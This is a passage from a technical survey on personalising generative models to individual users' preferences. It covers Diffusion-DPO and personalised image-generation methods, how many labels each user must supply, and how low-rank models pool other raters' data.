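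-\;&\Big(\|\epsilon^{-}-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{-},c,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon^{-}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^{-},c,t)\|^2\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_t^{+}$ is the preferred picture after mixing in noise $\epsilon^{+}$ at step $t$, and $x_t^{-}$ is the rejected picture with noise $\epsilon^{-}$. The network in training estimates the noise as $\epsilon_\theta$, and its frozen copy estimates it as $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The first line is the trained network's error on the preferred picture minus the frozen copy's error, so it is negative if training has reduced the error. The second line subtracts the same quantity for the rejected picture. $\Delta$ is negative when the network has improved more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one, and the minus sign in the loss turns this into a positive score gap. The factor $T$ compensates for the steps that training did not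 sample, $\omega(\lambda_t)$ weights each step by how noisy the image is, and $\beta$ has the same role as in ordinary DPO.

Suppose the frozen copy's denoising error is 0.100 on both pictures, and the trained network's is 0.098 on the preferred one and 0.102 on the rejected one. Then $\Delta=-0.004$. With $\beta=0.5$, $T=1{,}000$ and $\omega=1$, the score gap is 2, and the predicted chance that the person prefers the picture they chose is 88%. Very small changes in denoising error can represent a strong preference.

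The method works because a network is best at removing noise from the kinds of picture it is likely to generate. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the denoising objective as a proxy for likelihood. But the loss depends only on the difference between the network's errors on the two pictures, so it also falls if the network gets worse at both, as long as it gets worse by more on the rejected one.

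Diffusion-DPO improves automatic quality scores. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), the reward model ImageReward gave pictures by SDXL, an open model from 2023, a score of 0.51 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after Diffusion-DPO. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 0.58, and the paper's own new method reached 0.86. All three methods were trained on data pooled from many people.

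### An embedding from four pairs

Dang and colleagues considered a separate fine-tuned model for every person impractical. Their method, PPD, trains one generator for everyone and gives the trained network an extra input $u$ that represents the user. The loss is otherwise unchanged, and the frozen copy does not receive $u$. A user ID could serve as $u$, but it would contain no information about someone who was absent from training. PPD instead computes $u$ from examples:

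1. LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, receives four of the user's preference pairs with their captions and the user's choices. The prompt asks it to describe each picture, explain the differences and write a profile of the user.
2. PPD takes the model's internal state at the last token of that profile and uses this vector, not the text, as the user embedding.
3. The image generator, Stable Cascade, already has cross-attention layers, through which each part of the picture draws on the relevant words of the prompt. PPD adds parallel layers that draw on the user embedding, then sums the two results.
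4. Training adjusts only the added layers, which have 150 million weights. It sometimes replaces the embedding with zeros, so that the model can also work without a user.

A new user therefore needs to label four pairs, and the model needs no further training for them. Dang and colleagues trained it on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 800,000 pairs labelled by about 5,000 real people. They dropped 824 users who had labelled fewer than four pairs.

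The first experiment with PPD tested whether one generator could serve conflicting tastes. It used three simulated users, which were automatic scorers for how well the picture matched the prompt, beauty, and predicted human preference. PPD beat a pooled Diffusion-DPO model in 56%, 87% and 80% of comparisons respectively, as judged by the scorer it was targeting. Separate models, each trained for one scorer, did better than PPD, which achieved 70%, 54% and 77% of their gains over the original Stable Cascade.

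To test PPD on real users' data, Dang and colleagues showed GPT-4o four of a person's pairs and asked which of two new pictures that person would prefer. They asked about the new pictures in both orders and discarded inconsistent answers. This method matched people's actual choices 83% of the time. PPD beat Stable Cascade in 83% of comparisons for 277 users from the training data and 78% for 192 new users, or 81% overall. The paper's abstract, however, gives an average of 76%.

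These win rates combine the effect of personalisation with that of preference training in general. Stable Cascade had received none of PPD's preference training, and training it on everyone's pooled labels would also have improved its pictures. A fairer comparison is with Diffusion-DPO trained on pooled labels, but Dang and colleagues made that comparison on real users' preferences only through example pictures.

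They also checked that the embeddings differ between people. A classifier given only an embedding placed the right person among its top 16 guesses out of 300 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. But recognising a user is a different problem from predicting their choices. In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) probed each layer of a similar vision-language model. The middle layers were best for identifying users, at about 20 times the rate of chance, while the top four layers were best for separating liked pictures from disliked ones. PrefGen feeds both kinds of information to its image generator.

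### Borrowing from similar users

*Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents C-DPO, a method for personalising the editing of existing pictures. The paper argues that a system should learn from people with similar tastes, because a user may like things they have never asked for. In its example, someone who keeps adding stone fireplaces and leather sofas to pictures of living rooms may also like exposed ceiling beams.

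C-DPO trains a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, to write an editing instruction such as "change the sofa's color to hot pink". The diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev, then carries out the instruction, with an add-on that preserves the outlines of the original picture. Despite the paper's title, C-DPO does not fine-tune the diffusion model, so the preference loss is ordinary DPO on text.

C-DPO represents users and attributes, such as neon colours or floral patterns, as points in a graph, with links for likes and dislikes. A small network combines the information around each user into an embedding, which a further network converts into eight vectors placed before the prompt, much as in P-RLHF. The loss is

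$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C-DPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(u)+\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{v\in N(u)}w_{uv}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(v)}{\sum_{v\in N(u)}w_{uv}}$$

Both terms use a pair labelled by user $u$, but in the second term the model receives the embedding of a neighbour $v$ in place of $u$'s, as though the neighbour had made the same choice. $N(u)$ contains the three most similar users, and $w_{uv}$ is larger the more attributes the two users share. With $\lambda=0.15$, the neighbours' terms together count for 15% as much as the user's own. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 made the results worse, because the neighbours' tastes began to override the user's. The network can compute an embedding for a new user from some stated likes and dislikes alone, without retraining. If the user has no history and no close neighbours, the edits are generic.

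The training data came from 3,000 simulated users, each with 48 annotated editing instructions, and Dunlop and colleagues kept about 100 of these users for testing. They then recruited 50 people, showed them descriptions of ten simulated users' tastes, and asked which of three edits each user would prefer. The people chose C-DPO's edit 62% of the time, pooled DPO's 21%, and the edit from a version with a separate embedding for each user 17%. Personal embeddings without information from neighbours therefore did no better than pooled DPO, which ignores who the user is. The simulated tastes may exaggerate the value of neighbours, though, because Dunlop and colleagues generated them from demographic profiles, and real people may not fall into such neat groups.

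In a smaller study, ten people picked likes and dislikes from a list of 45 concepts and later saw edits of five objects, which they rated 4.6 out of 5 on average for matching their taste. When they could choose between the three methods, they picked C-DPO's edits from 45% of the time for a bag and a mug to 100% for a bowl and an apple. Because participants stated their preferences directly, the study shows that C-DPO can act on a list of likes, but it doesn't show that C-DPO can infer a real person's taste from their choices.

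### Learned embeddings that act on each word

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Premier* that vectors taken from a vision-language model lose information when passed to an image generator, because the two models represent pictures differently. Premier trains the user embedding through the generator itself, FLUX.1-dev. Each user gets 30 vectors of 1,024 numbers, which take up 61 kilobytes.

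In FLUX, every layer adjusts its tokens according to a modulation vector $y$, computed from the prompt and the current denoising step. Normally all text tokens share the same $y$. Premier adds two corrections for each token:

$$y_{i\ell}=y+a(u,p_i)+b_\ell(u,p_i)$$

Here $y_{i\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ in layer $\ell$. Both corrections depend on the user embedding $u$ and the text token $p_i$, so the same taste can affect "dog" and "field" differently. $a$ is the same in every layer, while $b_\ell$ varies. Two networks, shared by all users, compute both corrections.

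Premier applies the generator's ordinary training loss to pictures the user liked, and adds a penalty if different users' corrections are too similar. It doesn't use rejected pictures or DPO. Without the penalty, different users got similar pictures, and Premier's win rate over plain FLUX fell from 88% to 62%.

For a new user, Premier learns how to mix the embeddings of its 1,000 training users, which takes about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip. Mixing worked better than learning a new embedding from scratch when the user had fewer than eight pictures, but learning from scratch scored higher with many more pictures. The variety of training users also mattered. In a test on 20 users, the win rate fell from 88% to 71% when Premier had only 100 training users. *PIPE*, by Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, applies the same idea to a reward model, which represents a user's taste as a combination of basic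 user types.

Each training user had 40 to 80 examples, and each of 50 test users had eight. The examples came from a mostly simulated dataset that Mo and colleagues assembled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled pictures for each of 50,153 simulated users, according to a profile of about 50 attributes the user liked or disliked. A smaller part of the dataset contains real choices from Pick-a-Pic.

The 88% also comes from an automatic scoring model, taken from ViPer, a system that personalises pictures from users' written comments. ViPer itself won 68% of its comparisons with plain FLUX, and DrUM, which uses the text of past prompts, won 57%. Wang and colleagues also showed 40 experts six pictures that a user had liked, followed by two new ones. The experts preferred Premier's pictures to its rivals', but they were judging what someone else would like. On 20 users from PIP, a collection of individual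 users' histories with more varied tastes, Premier's win rate was only 68%. Bagel, a general-purpose model that received one liked picture and no training for the user, reached 66%.

A separate LoRA adapter for each user scored slightly higher than Premier with the automatic judge, winning 91% of comparisons with FLUX. But its images matched the prompts less closely, and one showed two aeroplanes when the prompt specified three. Each adapter took 1.2 hours to train on the user's eight pictures and occupied 10.7 megabytes. Premier's networks occupy 1.8 gigabytes but are shared by all users, so Premier needs less total storage than the adapters once there are more than about 170 users.

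### How much people disagree about pictures

Simulated users have simple, consistent tastes, and Pick-a-Pic rarely has several people judging the same picture. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset, PAMELA, to fill this gap. In it, 199 people gave about 70,000 ratings to 5,077 pictures generated by Flux 2 and Nano Banana, both released in 2025. Fifteen people rated each picture on a slider from bad to excellent, and the raters gave their age, gender and nationality.

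The raters often disagreed, and about 85,000 of the test comparisons come from sets of pictures that different users ranked in conflicting ways. According to Maerten and colleagues, a pooled model can do no better than chance on these comparisons. Their predictor, which combines the picture, the prompt, demographics and a learned user embedding, was right on 61% of them for known users and 55% for new ones. Many errors involved pictures that a person had scored nearly the same. Ignoring near-ties in the full test on new users raised accuracy from 66% to almost 80%.

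With 15 ratings from each new user, the predictor ordered 66.3% of their pairs correctly, against 64.3% for HPSv3, the best pooled reward model in the comparison. This small lead depends on the number of ratings, which Maerten and colleagues chose by looking at results on the test set. With either 5 or 20 ratings, accuracy was only 63.7% to 65.1%. Averaged over PAMELA and two older datasets, removing the user embedding reduced accuracy for known users from 73.1% to 71.2% but raised it for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%. Known users' ratings shape their embeddings during training, but the system has to guess a new user's embedding from similar users, and here the guesses lowered accuracy overall.

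Maerten and colleagues personalised pictures by searching for better prompts, without changing the generator's weights. A small language model writes 20 variations of the user's prompt, FLUX.2-dev renders them, the predictor scores the pictures for that user, and the best prompt becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops after at most five rounds. They chose this approach because it is simple and efficient. It doesn't require fine-tuning the image model for each user, and the same predictor can guide any generator that accepts text, even one whose weights are not public. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) also lists reuse as an advantage of reward models over direct preference training. However, a full search generates 100 pictures for one request.

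Six of the raters then made a total of 7,650 blind comparisons. Pictures optimised for the person judging scored 1065 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Pictures optimised for one of the other raters scored 1038, and the originals scored 1016. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer a picture optimised for them to the original about 57% of the time, and to a picture optimised for another rater about 54% of the time. So nearly half of the improvement did not depend on whose taste the system followed. Pictures optimised for HPSv3 scored 959, lower than the originals.

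### Midjourney's personal profiles

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, has offered personalisation since 2024. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company reasoned that prompts leave many things undefined, and that the model had been filling the gaps with the community's combined tastes.

Midjourney users choose between pairs of pictures on the website and then add a short code to their prompts. At the launch in June 2024, they had to rank at least 200 pairs, according to Dataconomy (2024). Nijijourney's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024) gives the same minimum for the company's anime-style model, which used only ratings made on a separate page. A later update reduced the minimum to 40 and let users keep several profiles and build "moodboards" from uploaded pictures. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says users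 can expect a fairly stable profile by 200 ratings and further improvement by 2,000, but "shouldn't practically need 10,000 anymore".

Midjourney has not disclosed how its personalization works. Its older documentation, *Personalization*, says only that the system "takes note of the kinds of images you prefer". It doesn't specify whether the ratings train an adapter, fit a vector, or guide generation in some other way, or how much a profile relies on other users' ratings. Users can share a profile by giving someone its code, and a setting from 0 to 1,000 controls how strongly it affects the picture. Profiles made for Version 7 also work in Version 8, as Midjourney announced when it launched Version 8. A short learned vector could explain these features, but so could a stored list of ratings from which the company fits something new for each version. The rating thresholds are the company's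 advice to customers, and it has published no measurements to support them.

### What differs from text

People can compare two pictures faster than two long answers, which they have to read first, so researchers can realistically ask each person for far more labels. PAMELA's raters scored an average of 365 pictures each, while people in PRISM made only a handful of comparisons.

Choices are also more useful relative to descriptions when the output is a picture. Dang and colleagues point out that people can easily pick the picture they like but struggle to describe their taste accurately. When they added a written profile of the user to the prompt, the generator often followed the profile and neglected the original request. Words can still convey taste. In two separate searches for the same PAMELA user, the language model arrived at the same phrase, "warm, golden light of a late afternoon".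 The user didn't have to write it, because the search supplied the wording and the predictor identified good results.

It is also hard to tell style from subject matter. Maerten and colleagues varied the two independently when they made their pictures and instructed the language model to keep the content of each prompt, but it still turned a prompt about plants on a concrete wall into a "mystical forest" for one user and a city street for another. Wang and colleagues tested Premier on four real-world preferences, three video games and one cartoon franchise, and counted it a success when the new pictures closely resembled the familiar characters. That is closer to learning a likeness, as DreamBooth does, than to learning how someone wants pictures in general to look.

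When both pictures in a preference pair come from the same prompt, they show roughly the same thing, so the user's choice between them has to depend largely on something else. Training only on liked pictures provides no such comparison. If all eight of a user's pictures show dogs at dusk, there is no way to tell from them whether the user likes dogs or dusk.

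## Why does it take so many annotations from each user?

Each preference label provides at most one bit of information, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) note in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, so 100 labels provide at most 100 bits. That is up to five bits per number if a system describes a user's taste with 20 numbers, but at most one bit for every 41 numbers if it uses 4,096, the width of Llama 2 7B.

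### Why the number of weights matters

The number of annotations needed can be calculated exactly for a simple kind of reward model. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) remove a language model's last layer and use the $d$ numbers that the remaining layers output as fixed features $\phi(x,y)$ of the prompt and the output. The score is a weighted sum of these features, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and training fits only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. When the model is fitted to one user, those weights represent that user's taste.

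Let $z$ be the difference between the two outputs' features, and $p$ the chance that the user prefers the first output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average comparison contributes this much information about the weights:

$$I=\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}\big]$$

After many comparisons $n$, the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights approaches $I^{-1}/n$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is never more than $\tfrac14$. If the entries of $z$ are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, each weight's squared error therefore averages at least $4/n$, and the total over all the weights is

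$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\;\gtrsim\;\frac{4d}{n}$$

To bring this total down to 0.8, a user must label about five pairs per weight, which means 100 pairs for 20 weights and about 20,000 for 4,096 weights. At 20 seconds per pair, labeling takes about half an hour for 20 weights and about 114 hours for 4,096. Even then, the predicted score gap for a new pair would typically be wrong by about 0.9, enough to predict a 71% chance when the true chance is 50%.

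The formula assumes that the features include whatever the user cares about, that the score is linear in them, and that the user's choices are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model. The unit variance refers to the differences between the two outputs' features, not to the features themselves. The 4 is a best case, which applies when the user finds both outputs about equally good. If the user would choose the same output 95% of the time, the comparison gives about a fifth as much information, because it shows which output is better but not by how much.

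### Fitting the labels without learning the taste

The formula also assumes that there are many more labels than weights. With too few labels, an unregularised fit fails. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) studies this failure in logistic regression, which is the same calculation as fitting a linear Bradley-Terry model. If the features are normally distributed and the labels are unrelated to them, the fit fails when there are more than half as many weights as labels. Some set of weights then almost certainly puts every training pair in the right order. Scaling up those weights makes every correct prediction more confident, which always reduces the loss further, so there is no finite best fit. If the labels do depend on the features, as a real user's would, the fit fails at a lower ratio of weights to labels, and that ratio approaches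 zero as the user's preferences become very firm.

A model with 60 weights can therefore usually fit 100 labels chosen by coin flip perfectly, and one with 4,096 weights practically always can. So a perfect score on one user's training labels is no evidence that the model has learned anything about that user.

### How prior knowledge reduces the number

Developers rarely fit a model without any prior assumptions. The simplest assumption is that the weights are probably small. Suppose that they come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and that their squares add up to 4 on average. A system that ignores the labels and sets every weight to zero then has an expected total error of 4. If it uses the labels as well, its error still can't fall below

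$$\frac{4d}{n+d}$$

With 100 labels, this limit is 0.67 for 20 weights and 3.9 for 4,096 weights. The assumption keeps the larger model's error from becoming extremely large, but the labels reduce that error by only about 2%.

Yao and colleagues make a more specific assumption that helps much more, which is that only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero. For example, someone might choose a phone only by its price, camera and interface. The best achievable error is then proportional to $k\log(d/k)/n$ instead of $d/n$. If 20 of 4,096 features matter, the error is about 38 times smaller, ignoring constants, even though nobody knows in advance which 20 they are. Finding the best set exactly would take far too long, so Yao and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. On 2,048 frozen features from Llama 3.2 1B, the penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%. It left about 90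 nonzero weights with 800 labels and about 150 with 3,200. However, these labels were pooled, and 800 is already more than most individuals would supply.

Other users' labels can provide an even stronger prior. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses many people's labels to find two to five combinations of 4,096 frozen features that describe how tastes vary. A new user's labels then only have to determine the weight of each combination. By the formula above, five weights would need 25 labels for an error of 0.8. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) proves that shared adapters similarly reduce the number of labels needed, but also finds that they introduce some bias, since the shared part may not capture each user's taste exactly.

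### Why most labels reveal little about one user

Labels reveal less about the user than the calculation so far assumes, because most outputs differ partly in general quality, and nearly everyone prefers the accurate answer or the picture with the right number of fingers. Suppose a user agrees with the majority 85% of the time. In 100 random pairs, only about 15 of their choices show a difference from other people. The other 85 rule out some unusual tastes, but a model trained on many users' pooled labels would have predicted them. If the system already assigns an 85% probability to agreement, a label provides 0.61 bits on average instead of one.

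Asking only about pairs the user feels strongly about may not help, because other users may share those preferences. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), strong preferences between screen designs matched the majority's choice 78% of the time, compared with 67% for weak ones.

People also answer inconsistently, and a mistake looks the same as a personal preference. If the user from the last example accidentally gives the wrong answer on 10% of all pairs, their real preference differs from the majority's on only about 6 of the 100 pairs. Of the 15 visible disagreements, 5 or 6 reflect a real difference and about 9 are mistakes, so a model that learns from all 15 learns mostly noise.

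More labels can average this noise out, but the number needed rises quickly as answers become less consistent. If a user flips 10% of their answers at random, on top of the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for, reaching the same accuracy takes at least 1.6 times as many labels. With 20% flipped, it takes at least 2.8 times as many. Inconsistency also limits how well any model can do, so *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) treats a user's consistency as one limit on the gains from personalisation.

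A user's annotations also have to cover a range of topics. Someone who has compared 50 answers about cooking has revealed little about how they want code explained. In the linear model, a feature's weight stays unknown if the two outputs in a pair never differ in that feature, however many such pairs the user labels. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers in which a system that always gives the highest-scoring one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons. An answer that rarely appears in the data can get too high a score by luck, and the system then chooses it. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by lowering the scores of answers unlike those in the data. They see this as a theoretical reason for the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

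A developer can learn more from each label by choosing carefully which outputs to compare. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing outputs that differ in ways the existing data covers poorly. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study another common procedure, in which a labeller picks the best of $N$ outputs and the developer pairs it with one of the rest. A larger $N$ makes each comparison more informative by widening the gap between the two outputs, but outputs of middling quality then rarely appear. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful. However, their analysis assumes that the labeller always finds the best output, and a real user would have to read all $N$ outputs to do that.

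### FaST: a questionnaire of under 100 questions

Thonet and colleagues designed FaST for users who will answer fewer than 100 questions. Every user gets the same questionnaire with the same ready-made answers to choose from, so the system doesn't have to generate new answers for each person before it has any data on them. It can also do most of the heavy computation once for everybody.

They built two datasets to test it:

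- **DnD** contains 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game, each with three possible actions. The "users" are ten characters, such as Grog, an impulsive half-orc barbarian. GPT-4o invented the characters, situations and actions.
- **ELIP**, short for "Explain Like I Prefer", contains 100 open-ended questions that people had asked online, each with four answers by GPT-4o. Its eight users are the possible combinations of three preferences: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and funny or impersonal.

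GPT-4o also supplied all the labels by role-playing each user and picking the option that user would like best. Training used half of the items, 64 for DnD and 50 for ELIP. Each choice among three options in DnD provides at most 1.6 bits of information, and each choice among four in ELIP provides at most 2, so both training sets contain at most about 100 bits per user.

FaST's reward model needs features that describe the answers, and FaST creates these without using anyone's choices. GPT-4o takes all the training questions with their possible answers and generates a list of 20 qualities in which the answers differ, such as caution or direct action for DnD, and humour or technical jargon for ELIP. It also describes what the lowest and highest scores mean for each quality. A small language model then rates every answer on each quality from 1 to 5. The final rating is the average of the possible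 ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each. For example, if the model gives a 3 a probability of 40% and a 4 a probability of 60%, the final rating is 3.6. Using only the most likely rating reduced test accuracy by between 2 and 9 points in all four combinations of dataset and rating model.

Only 20 weights remain to be learned for each user. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of an answer's 20 ratings and $\lambda_u$ is the user's list of weights, the probability that the user picks answer $y$ from the $K$ options is

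$$P(y\mid x,u)=\frac{e^{\lambda_u\cdot\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\lambda_u\cdot\phi(x,y_k)}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. FaST looks for the weights that make the user's actual choices most probable. The negative logarithm of this probability is $-\lambda_u\cdot\phi(x,y)$, which is linear in the weights, plus the logarithm of the sum, which is convex. The loss is therefore convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. Once the ratings were available, fitting all eight ELIP users took about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning full reward models for them took about 50 minutes on a data-centre chip.

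For Grog, the fitted weight was 0.26 for direct action and −0.18 for caution. If one action is rated 5 for directness and 1 for caution, another is rated the opposite way, and all other ratings are equal, their scores differ by 1.77. The model then predicts that Grog would choose the direct action 85% of the time. People can read these weights, but individual weights are not reliable. Grog's largest weight, 0.35, is for assessing and reducing risk, which is surprising for a reckless barbarian. The small model may have given high ratings for this quality to actions that were simply risky, or the fit may have divided the weight arbitrarily between related qualities.

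### How well the small model did

Thonet and colleagues compared FaST's reward model with two conventional reward models for each user. Both were built from a small language model, one by fine-tuning all its weights and the other by training only a LoRA adapter. The table shows how often each picked the user's favourite answer, averaged over five random splits of the data. Random guessing would score 33% on DnD and 25% on ELIP.

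| What training fitted to the user | Language model | DnD, training | DnD, test | ELIP, training | ELIP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | Llama 3.2 3B | 97.9% | 62.6% | 99.8% | 70.9% |
| LoRA adapter | Llama 3.2 3B | 78.7% | 58.8% | 86.1% | 71.0% |
| 20 feature weights | Llama 3.2 3B | 71.7% | 63.9% | 75.9% | 71.0% |
| All weights | Phi-4 Mini | 96.0% | 63.9% | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| LoRA adapter | Phi-4 Mini | 73.4% | 60.2% | 81.7% | 71.4% |
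| 20 feature weights | Phi-4 Mini | 75.3% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 75.3% |

The full reward model based on Llama almost memorised its DnD training items, scoring 97.9% on them, but scored only 62.6% on new ones. The best model with 20 weights, which was based on Phi-4 Mini, scored 69.4% on new items and only 6 points higher on its training items. Part of its lead over the full model came from using a different language model. When both reward models used the same one, the small model's advantage on DnD was 5.5 points with Phi and only 1.3 with Llama, and it had practically no advantage on ELIP with Llama.

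Increasing the number of features from 20 to 40 raised Phi's training accuracy on DnD from 75.3% to 78.5%, but its test accuracy stayed at about 69%. When users chose among several answers, fitting each choice as a whole improved test accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points over splitting it into pairs.

Thonet and colleagues also reduced the training set to 32, 16 and 8 items. The model with 20 weights, using Phi, outperformed the full reward model, using Llama, at every size. On ELIP it kept its accuracy with as few as 16 items. By the $4d/n$ formula, 16 items should be far too few for 20 separate weights. But choosing the right answer only requires the scores to be in roughly the right order, and the 20 qualities overlap. A funny answer to an ELIP question, for example, probably also contains more analogies and vivid images. The simulated users also differed in only three ways. The amount of data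 needed depends on how many independent ways answers and tastes vary, which here was probably much smaller than 20.

### From predicting choices to writing answers

In the last stage, Thonet and colleagues used the reward models to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, for each user. GPT-4o-mini then rated how well new answers suited the user, from 0 to 5. The table shows the improvement over the original model, whose average rating was about 3.1 on DnD and 2.7 on ELIP.

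| Method | DnD | ELIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaST with rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| FaST with online DPO | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Full reward model with rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| DPO on the user's choices | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| All training examples in the prompt, with a written description of the user | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All training examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
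| GPT-4o with the user's actual profile | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

FaST's advantage over DPO is modest and comes almost entirely from DnD. On ELIP, DPO's answers beat the original model's in 76% of comparisons, compared with 74% for FaST with rejection sampling, and DPO also placed higher in a tournament between all the methods. In the DnD tournament, DPO came second to last. Putting all the user's examples in the prompt worked less well than either method, though it helped to have the model first use them to write a description of the user. That result depends on the model, because current language models use long prompts much better than a 2024 model with 3 billion weights. FaST with rejection sampling still performed well on both datasets with only 16 training items.

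A questionnaire with fixed answers may not include what a user wants. Usually, none of the options was aggressive enough for Grog, and GPT-4o-mini rated the ones GPT-4o picked for him 2.9 on average, compared with 3.5 across all characters. FaST's answers for Grog scored 3.3. FaST had learned from the least cautious options that he prefers aggressive actions, and its answers were more aggressive than any of the options.

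In all of these results, GPT-4o wrote the options, proposed the qualities and chose the favourites, and a smaller model from the same family judged the outcome. A model that follows a written profile is probably more consistent than a person, and another language model can probably name its preferences. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that ELIP's simple profiles may not reflect the variety of real tastes, and they propose a study in which people answer the questionnaire themselves and rate the results.

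### Does personal training need extensive annotation?

Thonet and colleagues say that most work on preference training relies on far more labels than one person could reasonably supply, and that even data-efficient methods use about 1,000. Their results support this concern for a large reward model fitted to one user alone. After training on 50 or 64 items, it reproduced the training answers almost perfectly but got 28% to 37% of the new ones wrong.

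But it was still right about twice as often as chance on DnD, and nearly three times as often on ELIP. If its billions of weights had been trained from scratch, so few items could have taught it almost nothing. It starts from a language model that already represents humour, length and tone, so a short round of training mostly adjusts how much these count. DPO also starts from a pretrained model. It changed all the language model's weights using the choices from 50 ELIP items, and was competitive with FaST. A pretrained model therefore needs far fewer labels than its number of trainable weights suggests, at least when the user's taste is simple.

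Training a small part of a model for each user doesn't require extensive annotation. FaST needed a few dozen answers, and Xu and colleagues found that very small parts stop improving with even fewer. For simulated users whose preferences weighted five human-rated qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, increasing a new user's labels from 10 to 50 raised accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%.

Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), each of the 40 annotators labelled about 3,750 pairs, but tests of personalisation deliberately use only a few of those pairs. Xu and colleagues gave each user two weights that add up to one, so only one number could vary. For users whose labels also helped to train the shared part, accuracy was 70.7% with 100 labels each and 70.9% with 150. New users, with 50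 labels each, reached about 70%.

More labels could hardly have helped, since it doesn't take many to estimate one number. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as inconsistent choices or tastes that the shared part of the model can't express. A larger personal part could represent more of those tastes, but it would also need more labels from each user.

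## How far can other people's data reduce what a new user must supply?

Other people's labels can cut what a new user must supply from hundreds or thousands of labels to between 3 and 50. They show which qualities people's tastes differ on, so the new user's labels only have to show how much that user cares about each one. In tests with simulated users, the resulting models predicted choices 7 to 14 points more accurately than a pooled model. With real users, the improvement was 1 to 5 points, and some methods did no better than the pooled model.

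### Learning the features from many raters

FaST's 20 qualities came from a language model that read the answers. Barreto and colleagues learn such qualities from many people's choices instead, so nobody has to name them. In their reward-feature model, user $u$ gives an output the score

$$r_u(x,y)=w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features of the output and $w_u$ is the user's list of $d$ weights. One network computes the features for all users. Barreto and colleagues built it from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, by giving it a final layer that outputs $d$ numbers. Learning has two stages:

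1. Many raters compare outputs, and each label carries the rater's ID. Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together, so that the raters' actual choices become more probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. A new user labels some pairs. The network stays frozen, and training fits only the new user's $d$ weights. With fixed features this is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex, like FaST's fit.

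The model assumes that tastes are low-rank. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this idea comes from recommender systems. A table of scores with 1,000 users as rows and 10,000 outputs as columns has 10 million entries. If five features account for all of them, the table is the product of a 1,000-by-5 table of weights and a 5-by-10,000 table of features, which together have only 55,000 numbers. A new user adds 10,000 unknown scores to the large table but only five unknown weights. Nobody can list every possible prompt and answer in advance, so a network computes the features of each output it receives.

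The model can't represent how people differ if $d$, the number of features, is too small. If $d$ is too large, Barreto and colleagues warn, the model can turn into a collection of separate reward models, one for each rater, and a new user then gains nothing from the other raters' data.

They tested the model on simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length, share of adverbs, alliteration and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. This allows 8,192 different users. Sixty of them labelled the training pairs, and 500 others served as new users. The network never received the 13 properties, so it had to learn useful features from the labels.

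With 32 learned features, accuracy on new pairs was 54.8% after one label from the new user, 58.9% after five, 70.5% after ten, 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90. Thirty labels are enough in the sense that another 60 add only about two points, although the figure for 30 has a wide margin of error (plus or minus 7.9 points). A pooled model that used no labels from the new user got 62.6%, so a user who gave five labels got less accurate predictions than one who gave none. Many combinations of likes and dislikes fit five choices equally well, so the fitted one can easily be wrong.

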